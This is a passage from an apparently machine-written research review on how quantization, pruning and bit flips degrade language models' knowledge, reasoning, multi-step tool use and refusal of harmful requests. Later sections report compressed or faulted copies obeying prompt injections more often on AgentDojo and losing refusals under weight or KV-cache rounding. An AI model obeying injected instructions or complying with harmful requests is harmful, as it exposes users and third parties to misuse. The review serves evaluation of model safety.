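The boundary depends on more than the number of bits. In the scaling-law study, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could still recall facts at 2 bits if the groups of weights were small and there was enough calibration data, but no setting preserved their reasoning. Both abilities collapsed in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. A "2-bit" model with small groups actually uses more than 2 bits per weight, because a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit to each.

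### Pruning and the case against sturdy knowledge

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. In UNICOMP, von Rad and colleagues pruned half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights with a method called Wanda, and report that the pruned model kept 84% of its knowledge score but 40% of its reasoning score. Most of the knowledge tests are multiple-choice, and these percentages include points from guessing. On MMLU alone, the model fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, so it kept 43% of its score above chance, and it kept 25% of its GSM8K score. The pruned Qwen2.5-7B kept 90% of its above-chance MMLU score and 87% of its GSM8K score, but fell from 75.6% to 42.6% on the harder problems of MATH-500.

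Guessing distorts the comparison most when compression does heavy damage. Von Rad and colleagues also pruned two out of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that graphics processors can run faster. The Llama copy's reported knowledge retention was 61%, but its MMLU score was 27.6%, barely better than guessing. After correction for guessing, it had kept 7% of its performance on MMLU and 6% on GSM8K.

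One compressed model does show a large gap between factual knowledge and arithmetic reasoning that guessing can't explain. NVIDIA made Minitron-Depth by removing half of Llama's layers and retraining the rest to imitate the original. It scored 60.9% on MMLU, keeping 99% of the original's above-chance score, but fell to 30.0% on GSM8K. By the earlier calculation, it kept about 75% of the original's accuracy at each arithmetic step. In this model, the individual steps do seem to have become more fragile than factual answers.

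The strongest evidence that compression damages factual knowledge comes from comparing how well models recall facts with how well they read them from the prompt. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters to find what share of the weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

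| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions from memory | 30% |
| Web questions from memory | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a supporting passage | 50% |
| Search questions with a supporting passage | 60% |
| Questions where the passage contradicts the known fact | 70% |
| Learning a rule from 32 examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

A model given a supporting passage might still answer from memory. With a contradicting passage, the model has to repeat a made-up answer, so it cannot answer correctly from memory. In the last task, the model had to work out a rule for classifying lists of numbers, which requires almost no factual knowledge.

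A second pruning method narrowed the gap, with limits of 30% for trivia from memory, 40% for trivia with a passage and 50% for learning a rule. In another family of models, the limits were 20%, 30% and 50%. Smaller models trained from scratch on the same amount of text showed a similar pattern. Replacing a 30-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter one lowered recall performance by more than 5%, while a 6.7-billion-parameter model was still good enough for questions with a passage.

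The rule-learning results are weaker than they look, since guessing scores 50% on the two-way versions. A fall from 80% to 76% meets the 5% limit but removes 13% of the score above chance. When Jin and colleagues made one of these tasks harder, the tolerated pruning rose to 80%, which could mean that the original version had less above-chance accuracy to lose. This objection doesn't apply to the questions with and without passages, because guessing scores almost nothing on either kind and both are scored the same way. Jin and colleagues also cite two other studies from 2023 that found pronounced damage from pruning on knowledge-intensive tasks.

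These results can be consistent with UNICOMP's, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two studies compare different things. UNICOMP compares recognising a fact among four options with doing a calculation of several steps, whereas Jin and colleagues compare recalling a fact from memory with reading it in the prompt. A pruned model could be best at reading, worse at recall and worst at long calculations, which would fit both studies. UNICOMP also used the same tests for pruning and rounding, and mathematics scores generally fell more than multiple-choice knowledge scores under both, so pruning by itself does not reverse the order.

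Pruning may still be especially damaging to recall. Jin and colleagues conjecture that a model needs more parameters for each additional independent fact, but may need only a small shared set to process the prompt. If so, deleting a weight could erase part of a fact that is stored nowhere else. Rounding the weight to 4 bits keeps an approximate value, and the model often still answers correctly.

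Part of the evidence comes from pruning attention layers separately from feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text on its own. In one model, pruning 60% of the feed-forward weights hurt recall 14% more than pruning 60% of the attention weights. The two kinds of layer mattered about equally for learning a rule from examples. This fits the idea that feed-forward layers store many of the facts, but the experiment does not test how many weights each fact needs.

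The abilities a model keeps also depend on what the compression method is designed to preserve. Pruning methods use sample texts, usually ordinary web pages, to select which weights to keep. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science problems instead, a pruned Llama's GSM8K score rose from 36.9% to 55%, while its knowledge scores held up. They suspect that developers have tuned compression methods to commonly reported knowledge exams. If they are right, this tuning may partly explain why knowledge appears to survive compression so well.

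### How far knowledge is sturdier

Knowledge exam and short reasoning performance both hold up in 8-bit copies and well-tuned 4-bit copies of models with at least 7 billion parameters, and neither is clearly more robust. The claim that knowledge survives compression better than reasoning is best supported at 3 bits, where multiple-choice knowledge holds up much better than multi-step mathematics. At 2 bits, the claim holds only for larger models with favourable settings, because standard 2-bit rounding destroys both abilities.

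Not all factual knowledge survives compression. Unaided recall is already patchy at 4 bits, and pruning breaks it before it breaks the ability to use a passage in the prompt. An agent that can look things up depends less on recall and more on reading, so a drop in closed-book accuracy could overstate the harm to its work. A steady MMLU score could also hide harm to its calculations.

All of this evidence concerns compression. Random weight noise and hardware faults distribute damage differently, so the order found under rounding or pruning may not hold for them.

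## Multi-step tool use under quantization and hardware faults

Even with careful 4-bit rounding, results are mixed for agents that call tools over many steps, unlike the results for knowledge exams. Some studies find no measurable drop in the final score, while others find that the quantized models complete at least 10% fewer tasks than the originals.

### The same score with twice as many wrong calls

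Jang and colleagues ran agents on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model and uses tools to look up and change records in a database. Only the agent has tools in the retail tasks, but in the telecom tasks the customer also has some, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the agent must ask the customer to use them. A run ends when the customer closes the conversation, when ten of the agent's tool calls have failed, or after 300 steps.

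The experiment tested four models in both domains and two older ones in telecom only, making ten combinations of model and domain. Each combination had 456 runs at each level of precision, four for each of 114 tasks. The simulated customer always ran at 16 bits, so only the agent's precision changed.

None of the ten final scores changed significantly between 16 bits and 4. Five rose and five fell. In telecom, however, Google's Gemma-4-31B called tools it did not have about twice as often:

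| Telecom agent | Score, 16 bits | Score, 4 bits | Wrong-tool calls, 16 bits | Wrong-tool calls, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

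Rounding Gemma-4-31B to 4 bits raised its number of wrong-tool calls from 649 to 1,646. The increase appeared between 8 bits and 4, since the 8-bit copy made slightly fewer such calls than the original. Only three of the 1,646 calls named a tool that the original had never tried to call. Nearly all the names belong to real tools that the customer has and the agent lacks. For example, the agent would try to check the phone's status bar itself instead of asking the customer to do it. Rounding made an existing confusion about roles more frequent, as the margin account predicts when the runner-up is an error the original already makes.

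Qwen-3.5-27B was the only other model with a significant increase, and its rate stayed near 1%. The Qwen-3.6 models rarely confused the two sets of tools at any precision. In retail, where the typical error was an identifier that matched no record, Gemma-4-26B's error rate rose from 4.2% to 5.7%, though the increase may be due to chance.

Jang and colleagues suggest that developers measure how often the original model calls the wrong tool before they quantize it. A high rate signals risk, but it does not determine how much worse the model will get. Gemma-4-26B started at almost the same rate as the larger Gemma model, yet its wrong-tool calls rose by only about 5%.

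For Gemma-4-31B, these results support the claim that agent decisions can be more sensitive to quantization than factual answers are. Its error rate per call rose by 19 percentage points, whereas 4-bit copies of models usually lose a point or two on MMLU. The comparison is indirect, because nobody gave this copy a knowledge test, and it rests on one strongly damaged combination out of ten. The Gemma and Qwen copies also used different rounding methods. Every agent kept its cache at 16 bits, so the experiment does not test the effect of rounding it.

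### How the error budget hid the damage

The original Gemma-4-31B made 1.45 failed calls per run in telecom, and the 4-bit copy made 3.64. In runs with at least one failed call, both still completed the task 55% of the time. The copy needed more calls to do so, 9.4 per run instead of 7.3, but it usually stayed within the limit of ten failed calls.

To measure how much this room mattered, Jang and colleagues rescored the recorded runs under stricter limits, counting only those that succeeded with no more than K failed calls. At K = 10, the benchmark's own limit, the original scored 1.3 points higher than the copy. The gap grew to 7.5 points at K = 5 and 16.7 at K = 2. From K = 10 to K = 2, the original's score fell from about 67% to 57% and the copy's from about 65% to 40%. In the other nine combinations, the gap widened by at most 0.2 points.

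This rescoring turns failed calls into failed runs by definition, so a copy that makes more failed calls will tend to score worse. The result is not entirely circular, because extra failed calls do not widen the gap when they occur in runs that fail anyway, as some did. The copy used up all ten failed calls in 46 runs, and the original did so in 5. The extra 41 runs are 9% of the total, but the final score fell by only 1.3 points. Nobody has rerun the agents under the stricter limits, and an agent that knew about the limit might act more carefully.

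The equal recovery rates also don't rule out a small loss in the copy's ability to recover. The copy made failed calls in some runs that would have had none at 16 bits. If those runs were on easier tasks, they would raise the copy's recovery rate and could hide such a loss.

### Repeated mistakes

In one published transcript, the 4-bit Gemma copy called a tool for checking the customer's SIM card, received a message that the tool did not exist, and repeated the identical call nine times until the run ended. In another, the copy correctly diagnosed a slow network setting and got the customer to change it, but then failed the task by repeating calls to tools it did not have.

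Failed calls often seem to come in groups. If the original's 1.45 failed calls per run were independent and spread evenly over all runs, about 1.6% of runs would contain five or more, but 11% did. Part of the difference could be that some tasks make agents more likely to try the customer's tools. But in the transcripts, agents also sometimes repeated a failed call many times, which fits the claim that errors make later errors more likely. The agents always picked the top-scoring token, which makes exact repetition more likely than random sampling would.

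Repetition also inflates the error rate, since ten identical failed calls count as ten errors. It cannot explain the whole rise from 19.5% to 38.3%, because fewer of the copy's runs had no failed calls.

Rounding showed no sign of worsening the effect of a long history. The rounded copy called the wrong tool 1.3 to 2.0 times as often as the original at every stage of a run, and this ratio did not rise steadily. Both models made fewer wrong-tool calls when their histories were longest. The simplest explanation is that rounding made the first mistake more likely, and that a tendency to repeat mistakes, which the original already had, multiplied the effect.

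In a further experiment, a program checked each call against the list of available tools before passing it on, and prompted the model up to three times to correct an invalid call. This raised the 4-bit Gemma copy's score from 65.4% to 71.3% and lowered its recorded rate of wrong-tool calls to 2.9%. Part of that drop occurred because the check stopped invalid calls before the benchmark could count them as errors.

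This was the only significant gain among 15 combinations of model and precision. With 15 independent comparisons, a result this strong would appear by chance more than one time in five. But it appeared where rounding had added the most errors, as Jang and colleagues' explanation predicts. The original also gained 2.2 points, and the difference between the two gains was not significant.

### Coding agents that start or stop using their tools

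*Beyond Accuracy* compares four coding models with their 4-bit copies on 115 competition programming problems, with three attempts at each problem. The agents could run their programs up to five times before submitting. No copy scored significantly worse than its original.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 27 attempts at 16 bits, 17 of them without running any code. After AWQ rounding, it solved 25 and ran code in all of them. The quantized model may have written worse first drafts and then repaired them, or it may have become more likely to test its work. The study's count of loop-based solutions can't separate these explanations, because it includes every solution where the agent ran a program at least once, even if the first version was correct. The shift also appeared on problems that both versions solved, which fits the second explanation.

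Mistral's Devstral changed in the opposite direction, trying to use the tool on 42% of problems at 16 bits and on 21% after GPTQ rounding. Most of its calls were invalid at any precision, so it lost little by making fewer. Running a test and skipping it can both be acceptable, and rounding can change that choice often without changing the score.

The flat scores are weak evidence that rounding was harmless, because these models solved few problems even before rounding. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 13.9% to 10.7% under AWQ, losing almost a quarter of its successes, though the drop was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

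### Where the final score does fall

*Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Rounding to 4 bits lowered their performance by 1% to 3% on tool use and workflows, but by 10% to 15% on real-world applications. The tool-use test separately measures skills such as choosing a tool or reading its output, and in the workflow test, the model writes out a plan. The real-world applications are interactive tasks, such as simulated science experiments, text adventures and database queries.

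The number of steps alone could explain this difference. If rounding lowered the accuracy of each step by 2%, an agent that never repaired a mistake would lose 10% of its successes on tasks with five steps and 15% on tasks with eight. But the short and long tasks also differ in content, and each real-world test has only 20 to 90 environments, so the result for any one model is noisy.

Models varied widely around these averages. On some workflow tasks, Qwen2.5-3B lost up to half of its score at 4 bits, while the 32-billion-parameter version lost nothing. Dong and colleagues also report that compression did more harm to tool calls written in JSON, a strict data format, than to those written as ordinary text. This suggests that output that must be exact is more sensitive to compression, regardless of task length.

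*SteerDistill* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on the effect of length. It introduces a training method for quantized agents and, for comparison, also tests copies rounded to 4 bits with GPTQ and not trained further. These copies lost 11% to 13% of the originals' average score over five benchmarks. The table shows the share of successes lost on the four benchmarks for which the study gives a maximum number of steps.

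| Benchmark | Maximum steps | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 4 | 15% | 13% | 14% |
| WebShop, simulated online shopping | 15 | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | 50 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| τ²-bench | 200 | 18% | 11% | 12% |

The table is evidence against a simple rule that longer tasks suffer more. All three models lost a larger share on search questions than in ALFWorld, although ALFWorld allows more steps. This comparison has two limits. The maximum number of steps may differ from the number a task takes, and the search test accepts only exact answers, so a small change of wording can count as an error.

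The copies lost 5.8 to 7.1 points on τ²-bench, where Jang and colleagues found no significant change. The models in the *SteerDistill* experiments were mostly smaller, had extra training on agent tasks before rounding, and used a different rounding method. Plain GPTQ was also only a baseline for a new method, so it may not have been tuned much. The two sets of results may not conflict, because Jang and colleagues could rule out only changes of more than 7.5 points in seven of their ten combinations, and all three losses here are smaller than that.

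Rounding also made successful runs longer. On τ²-bench, successful runs by the plain 4-bit copy of Qwen3-8B averaged 13.8 steps and 5.3 tool calls, compared with 11.4 and 4.2 for the original, and used 46% more input tokens. The averages cover different sets of tasks because the two models did not succeed on all the same ones, but the increase in calls is close to the 29% in the Gemma experiment. The extra steps therefore offset part of the saving from 4-bit weights.

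### Errors that produce no error message

An agent can repair an invalid tool name because the program reports it at once, but many of the failures that Cui and colleagues describe involved valid calls. In one case, the 4-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen3-8B had to write three short texts to three files and swapped two of the texts. In another, the user asked to remove a company from a list of stocks without naming it. The original model asked which company the user meant before deleting anything. The 4-bit copy deleted the wrong company, then asked, and then deleted the right one too, which left the list empty.

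Cui and colleagues studied such errors by comparing a quantized agent's failed runs with the original model's successful runs on the same tasks. They looked for the first turn at which the two runs changed the environment differently, then restored the state before that turn and let the quantized agent try again four times. On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, the agent succeeded at least once in four tries at only 9.6% of these turns. When the original model gave it hints about what it had overlooked, it did so at 82.3%.

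This suggests that sampling again would not have fixed most of these errors. The agent could usually choose the right action once it knew which requirement it had missed. But these turns come from failed runs, so they overrepresent decisions that the agent finds hard. Cui and colleagues do not report how often the original model would have chosen correctly at the same points, so we cannot attribute all of these errors to rounding. The result also depends on how randomly the agent samples, since four tries with almost no randomness would be nearly identical.

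The 9.6% is consistent with the 55% recovery rate of the 4-bit Gemma copy. That copy received an error message after each failed call and could continue in many ways, whereas these retries restarted from before the mistake with no new information. An agent's ability to recover from errors depends heavily on whether its environment reports them.

The agent trains on its own corrected runs until it no longer needs the hints, a method that resembles DAgger. This brought the 4-bit agents' average scores to within one point of the original agents'.

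### From 8 bits to 2

The three models in Prejzner's study, which used Polish prompts, all collapsed between 3 bits and 2, but they failed in different ways.

At 2 bits, the 11-billion-parameter model made up a result at the first step, without calling a tool, in 37 of its 64 failures. In 15 of those, it reused the temperature from an example sentence in its instructions (7.5 °C in Kraków). A 7-billion-parameter model made from the larger one by pruning and retraining typically failed after four steps, but at 3 bits it usually continued until the step limit. The third model, a Polish adaptation of Llama, chose wrong values and call sequences at every precision.

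The early failures of the 11-billion-parameter model have little to do with task length. Most of these runs went wrong at the first decision, before errors could accumulate. At this level of damage, a single-step test would have detected the problem.

Length may matter more at 3 and 4 bits. Prejzner reports results separately for short and long chains of tool calls, in Polish and English. Combining the languages gives the following success rates:

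| | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11B, 2–3 calls (18 tasks) | 89% | 83% | 83% | 0% |
| 11B, 4–6 calls (22 tasks) | 91% | 36% | 68% | 5% |
| 7B, 2–3 calls (18 tasks) | 56% | 78% | 72% | 11% |
| 7B, 4–6 calls (22 tasks) | 27% | 23% | 18% | 0% |

The larger model kept 94% of its successes on short chains at 3 bits. If every call carried the same added risk of failure, it should have kept about 88% on chains twice as long, but it kept 75%. At 4 bits, it kept only 40%. These losses seem too large to come only from the extra chances to fail. However, most of the long chains and almost none of the short ones use a tool that lists nearby cities in a misleading order, so the long tasks may be harder for a reason other than length. The overall dip at 4 bits was not significant after Prejzner removed near-duplicate tasks and corrected for multiple comparisons.

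At 8 bits, the smaller model often called two tools correctly and then wrote the third tool's name in the wrong field. A program that allowed one repair of each malformed call raised the smaller model's overall score from 45% to 57%, but it did not help the larger model at the same precision. Because the smaller model's fault appeared at a particular point in the chain, a constant step accuracy would describe such an agent poorly.

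Random sampling could change the results more than rounding did. When the 11-billion-parameter model sampled tokens at random, three repetitions at 8 bits completed 49, 48 and 8 of the 67 tasks, and three at 3 bits completed 51, 43 and 13. The bad repetitions started normally, but then malformed tool calls led to more malformed calls. This cascade also happened at 8 bits, so it does not require heavy rounding.

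### Hardware faults in a single reply

The effect of a flipped bit depends on the number format and on which bit flips. If the weight −0.12 from the earlier rounding example is stored in the 16-bit format float16, flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies the weight by 65,536, to about −7,900. The 4-bit code for the same weight is 4, and flipping its highest bit gives 12, which changes the stored value only from −0.10 to 0.30.

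Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found this pattern in practice, with models recovering best from bit flips in rounded integers and worst from flips in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a longer exponent. In one experiment on yes-or-no questions, flips of the highest exponent bit lowered accuracy to 63%, while flips of any other bit left it at 80% or more. Rounding can thus make a model sturdier against bit flips even if it makes the model more fragile in other ways, although the scales that convert the integers back are usually still floating-point numbers.

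The experiments tested three models from 2023 and 2024 on 13 tasks. A single flipped bit lowered average accuracy by at most about 4 points on multiple-choice tests and 5 points on tasks with written answers. Correcting for guessing eliminates the gap between these figures. The largest multiple-choice loss was on yes-or-no questions, where the flipped bit removed 13% of the accuracy above chance. The largest loss on written answers was on programming problems, where it removed 12% of the successes.

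Faults in the early and middle layers barely lowered accuracy, because later layers dampened them, while faults in the last three or four layers lowered it more. Errors in the early steps of a long answer were less likely to be corrected than later ones. For one mathematics problem, faults at most steps left the answer correct nearly every time, but faults at two steps lowered accuracy by up to 10%. Huang and colleagues suggest that some tokens, such as the numbers in a calculation, matter more than others. This supports the view that a few sensitive decisions account for much of the risk.

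### Do agents absorb faults or amplify them?

Rubey and colleagues compared 6,814 clean and faulty runs on 218 tasks from three agent benchmarks. Each faulty run had two flipped bits in one weight. On one of the benchmarks, HomeBench, which asks for smart-home commands in a single reply, faults lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B from 75.6% to 71.4%, a relative loss of about 6%. Huang and colleagues had found nearly the same relative loss, averaged over all 13 of their tasks, after flipping two bits in one weight of one of the smaller models they tested.

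Only AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as handling messages and bank transfers, gave the agents several turns to correct themselves. When faults produced malformed tool calls, the two Qwen models still completed about a quarter of the runs, and IBM's Granite completed 3%. The agents tried again after either finding that nothing had changed in the environment or comparing the failed call with the tool's description. A test that stopped at the first reply would have counted all of these runs as failures.

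Other faults made a model repeat one token until it reached its output limit. These "token storms" occurred in 1% to 11% of runs, depending on the model. No agent recovered from one, partly because AgentDojo ends a run when a turn makes no progress. Restarting the model from a clean copy of the weights might rescue some of these runs.

Agents therefore recover from some errors that would be final in a single reply, but they also have more turns in which a fault can show up. No study has measured which effect is larger. Rubey and colleagues do not report overall success on AgentDojo with and without faults, but a rough estimate is possible for Qwen3.6-27B, which had token storms in 11.3% of its runs. If about half of those runs would otherwise have succeeded, the storms alone lowered its success rate by roughly 6 points, somewhat more than the whole loss on HomeBench. This suggests that multi-step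 tool use mildly amplifies the effect of faults, though the difference could easily come from the tasks.

Faults also increased the compute needed to run the agents. Across the three benchmarks, Qwen3.6-27B produced 38% more output tokens in faulty runs, and runs with token storms accounted for 96% of the increase. Token storms are easy to detect. Errors are harder to detect in fluent runs where the agent made a valid call with a wrong number or updated the wrong transaction. As with the swapped files, nothing in the environment reported an error. The study gives examples of such runs but not their frequency.

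On AgentDojo, faults hardly changed the average rate at which agents obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the data they read (prompt injection). Rubey and colleagues then chose one fault that had led to a successful attack and ran Qwen3.6-27B with that fault on every task. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31% for the original model, and the agent completed 58% of its ordinary tasks, up from 56%. A developer who measured only task completion would have judged the faulty copy slightly better than the original.

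## Refusal under perturbation, in one reply and over many turns

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Knowledge exams contain no such requests, and most tool-use benchmarks contain few. A perturbed copy of a model could therefore do well on both and still refuse harmful requests less often than the original.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. This could make refusal fragile, because one flipped token near the start can turn a refusal into a harmful answer, and a user who wanted that answer has no reason to point out the mistake.

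Refusal could also be sturdy because it depends on only a few tokens, so errors have little chance to compound. Suppose a perturbation gives every important token a 0.1% chance of a harmful flip. If five tokens settle a refusal, 99.5% of refusals survive. If a tool-use run has 1,000 important tokens and no way to repair mistakes, only 37% of runs survive. This comparison assumes that the margins are equally wide in both cases. If refusals have thin margins, their tokens flip more easily, and many refusals can fail even though each depends on only five tokens.

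### Lost refusals with unchanged text quality

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, measured text quality and refusal in 51 combinations of model and number format. The six models had about 1 to 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, quality fell by less than 2 points or improved, while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. A tenth combination narrowly missed the quality limit.

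| Model | Format | Change in text similarity | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4 bits | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4 bits | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4 bits | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4 bits | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, about 3 bits | +1.0 | −13.6 |
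| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4 bits | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | −2.1 | −11.4 |

A developer who checked only the quality column could have approved all ten copies. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies in the study are in this table. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of the sixth model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost both quality and refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

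The quality column reports BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how closely a reply resembles a reference answer, so it does not show that the copies kept their abilities. For example, "The train leaves at 9:50" closely resembles "The train leaves at 9:15" but gives the wrong time. Rounding is also unlikely to make a 1-billion-parameter model much better, so a rise of 8 points probably reflects a change in the style or length of its replies. Kadadekar's quality measures do not include the study's two knowledge exams.

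The two largest drops may not come entirely from rounding. AWQ and GPTQ round weights differently, yet they raised the similarity score of Llama 3.2 1B by almost the same amount. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files, apparently including the baselines, in llama.cpp and ran the AWQ and GPTQ copies in other programs. If those programs format prompts differently, that alone could change the style of the replies and the refusal rate.

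The size of the drops also depends on how refusals are counted. When a judge model read the replies, the largest change was 51 points instead of 68 among the GPTQ copies, and 8 points among the 3-bit GGUF copies, which would remove the 3-bit Llama copy from the table. Kadadekar nevertheless reports that relabelling with a second judge model changed none of the ten classifications.

Even with these doubts, a drop of more than 50 points under either way of counting is too large to ignore. The study gives developers good reason not to assume that a model's refusal behavior is intact because it still writes fluently. It does not establish that refusal fails before factual knowledge or tool use, and it provides little evidence about models with more than 7 billion parameters.

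### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kadadekar's table contains only losses because it lists the copies that became more dangerous. Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies, prompt by prompt, and found one significant shift toward refusal and one away from it. Kaya also tested an 8-bit copy of each model to check how much refusal changes when rounding does almost no damage.

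In a stress test of 562 harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 18.0% at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. On 400 adversarially worded requests, Llama-3.2-3B complied less often at 4 bits (34.8%) than at full precision (45.0%). Qwen2.5-3B did not change significantly on the adversarially worded requests, nor did Llama-3.2-3B in the stress test, and Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either. On another set of unsafe requests, however, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 3.8 percentage points more often than the original (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.0).

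The Llama copy did not become better at recognising harm. It also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in a similar style, up from 9.5%. This second comparison was exploratory, but the two results suggest that the copy became more cautious about that style of writing.

The size of the Qwen shift is uncertain. The estimate was 6.2 points using a judge model and 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4, using Kaya's reading of a sample of replies. Most of the disagreement was over replies that the program cut off after 128 tokens, just as they began to comply. Kaya was the only human reader, though the replies did not show which model had written them.

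### Is quantization just noise?

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits is one of many ways to change them by a given amount. The shifts could be each model's typical reaction to any change of that size, or they could depend on the pattern of rounding errors. To distinguish between these explanations, Kaya built copies with artificial errors.

Let W be the original weights and E the rounding error, which is the rounded weights minus W. A copy with weights W + aE has the same rounding error, scaled by a. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of harmful replies in the test where each model had shifted.

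| Scale of the error, a | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (every error reversed) | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| ½ | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| 1 (the 4-bit copy) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 2 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The response is nearly linear, and reversing the errors reversed the direction of the estimate. Neither reversed copy differed significantly from its original, but both differed clearly from the real 4-bit copy.

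Kaya also built six copies of each model with random errors of the same size. Kaya made three by shuffling the real errors among neighbouring weights and three by adding Gaussian weight noise, which draws each error from a bell curve. The six shifts averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, and neither average differed significantly from zero.

The additive-noise account, in which changes in margins average zero, fits most of the changes in individual replies. In the stress test, the 4-bit Llama copy changed the label on 18.5% of requests, but changes in the two directions cancelled out. Even the 8-bit copies changed the label on 3% to 10% of requests without significantly shifting the refusal rate.

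The two net shifts don't fit this description. They suggest that one pattern of rounding errors can push the margins of many refusals in the same direction. For small changes to the weights, a margin should change roughly in proportion to the error. Halving the error should then roughly halve the shift, and reversing the error should reverse the shift, which is close to what Kaya observed.

Calling quantization just noise is misleading, because a developer releases one copy of the model with one fixed set of errors. Random errors may leave refusal unchanged on average across many possible copies, but if the released copy refuses less often, testing it on more requests will only measure that shift more precisely.

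The evidence that real rounding errors differ from random ones is weaker. Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of requests but not for the choice of random errors. The six copies of Llama-3.2-3B with random errors produced shifts from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The copy with real rounding errors shifted by −10.3 points, less than two standard deviations from their average, so it could be an unusual draw from the same distribution. For Qwen2.5-3B, the standard deviation is about 2 points, and the copy with real errors lies nearly three standard deviations from the average of the random copies.

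Random noise can shift refusal too. Gaussian noise shifted it by +2.0, +1.1 and −2.5 points in the three Qwen copies and by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8 points in the three Llama copies. The interval for the largest shift is 2.2 to 10.8 points. Three draws per model are too few to show how often noise of this size does noticeable harm. Kaya also cites a study by Razan and Shivam in which a formula based on weight noise predicted too few lost refusals in real 4-bit copies. The lost refusals were the ones that had been weakest in the original model, as the margin account predicts.

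The number of bits does not determine the result either. A 4-bit AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B shifted by +4.8 points, about as much as the default 4-bit copy, but an AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B shifted by only +1.0 points. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF format, did not significantly shift either model. Kadadekar found that judged refusal changed by at most 2.7 points in six Q4_K_M copies. These results are encouraging for Q4_K_M users, but they cover only small models.

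Standard quality checks can miss such a shift. The Llama copy with half the rounding error complied 5.8 points less often than the original, but its perplexity on the original's harmless replies rose by only about 0.5%.

### Rounding the cache

The results so far concern rounded weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* rounded only the KV cache, in 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance, on a set of 520 harmful requests.

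| Model | Cache at 4 bits | Cache at 3 bits | Cache at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4% | 52% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 92% |

Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits but lost nearly all of them at 2. The bell-curve formula predicts such a sudden collapse if most refusals have similar margins. Mistral-7B started losing refusals earlier, so its margins may vary more.

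Qwen2.5-7B is a poor example of damage that affects only refusal. Its perplexity had already grown about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, and it followed instructions exactly on 16.8% of prompts, down from 69.5%. A developer would notice a failure on that scale. Keeping the cache of its first two layers at 16 bits reduced the loss of refusals at 4 bits from 90% to 2%, so most of the damage came from a small part of the model.

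Mistral-7B is more worrying. At 4 bits, it complied with 15% of the requests it had originally refused, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. However, the 15% leaves out any requests that the original accepted and the 4-bit copy refused. The original refused 328 of the 520 requests, so the copy could have newly refused some of the other 192, and the net drop in refusals may be smaller than 15%.

The replies diverged early, which gives some support to the idea that the first tokens settle a refusal. In all 465 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B lost at 4 bits, the 4-bit copy's reply differed from the original's at the first token. In Mistral's 50 lost refusals, 8% of the replies diverged at the first token, 74% at tokens 2 to 10, and the rest by token 31. However, the first different token may not have decided the outcome, since a reply can begin with different words and still refuse.

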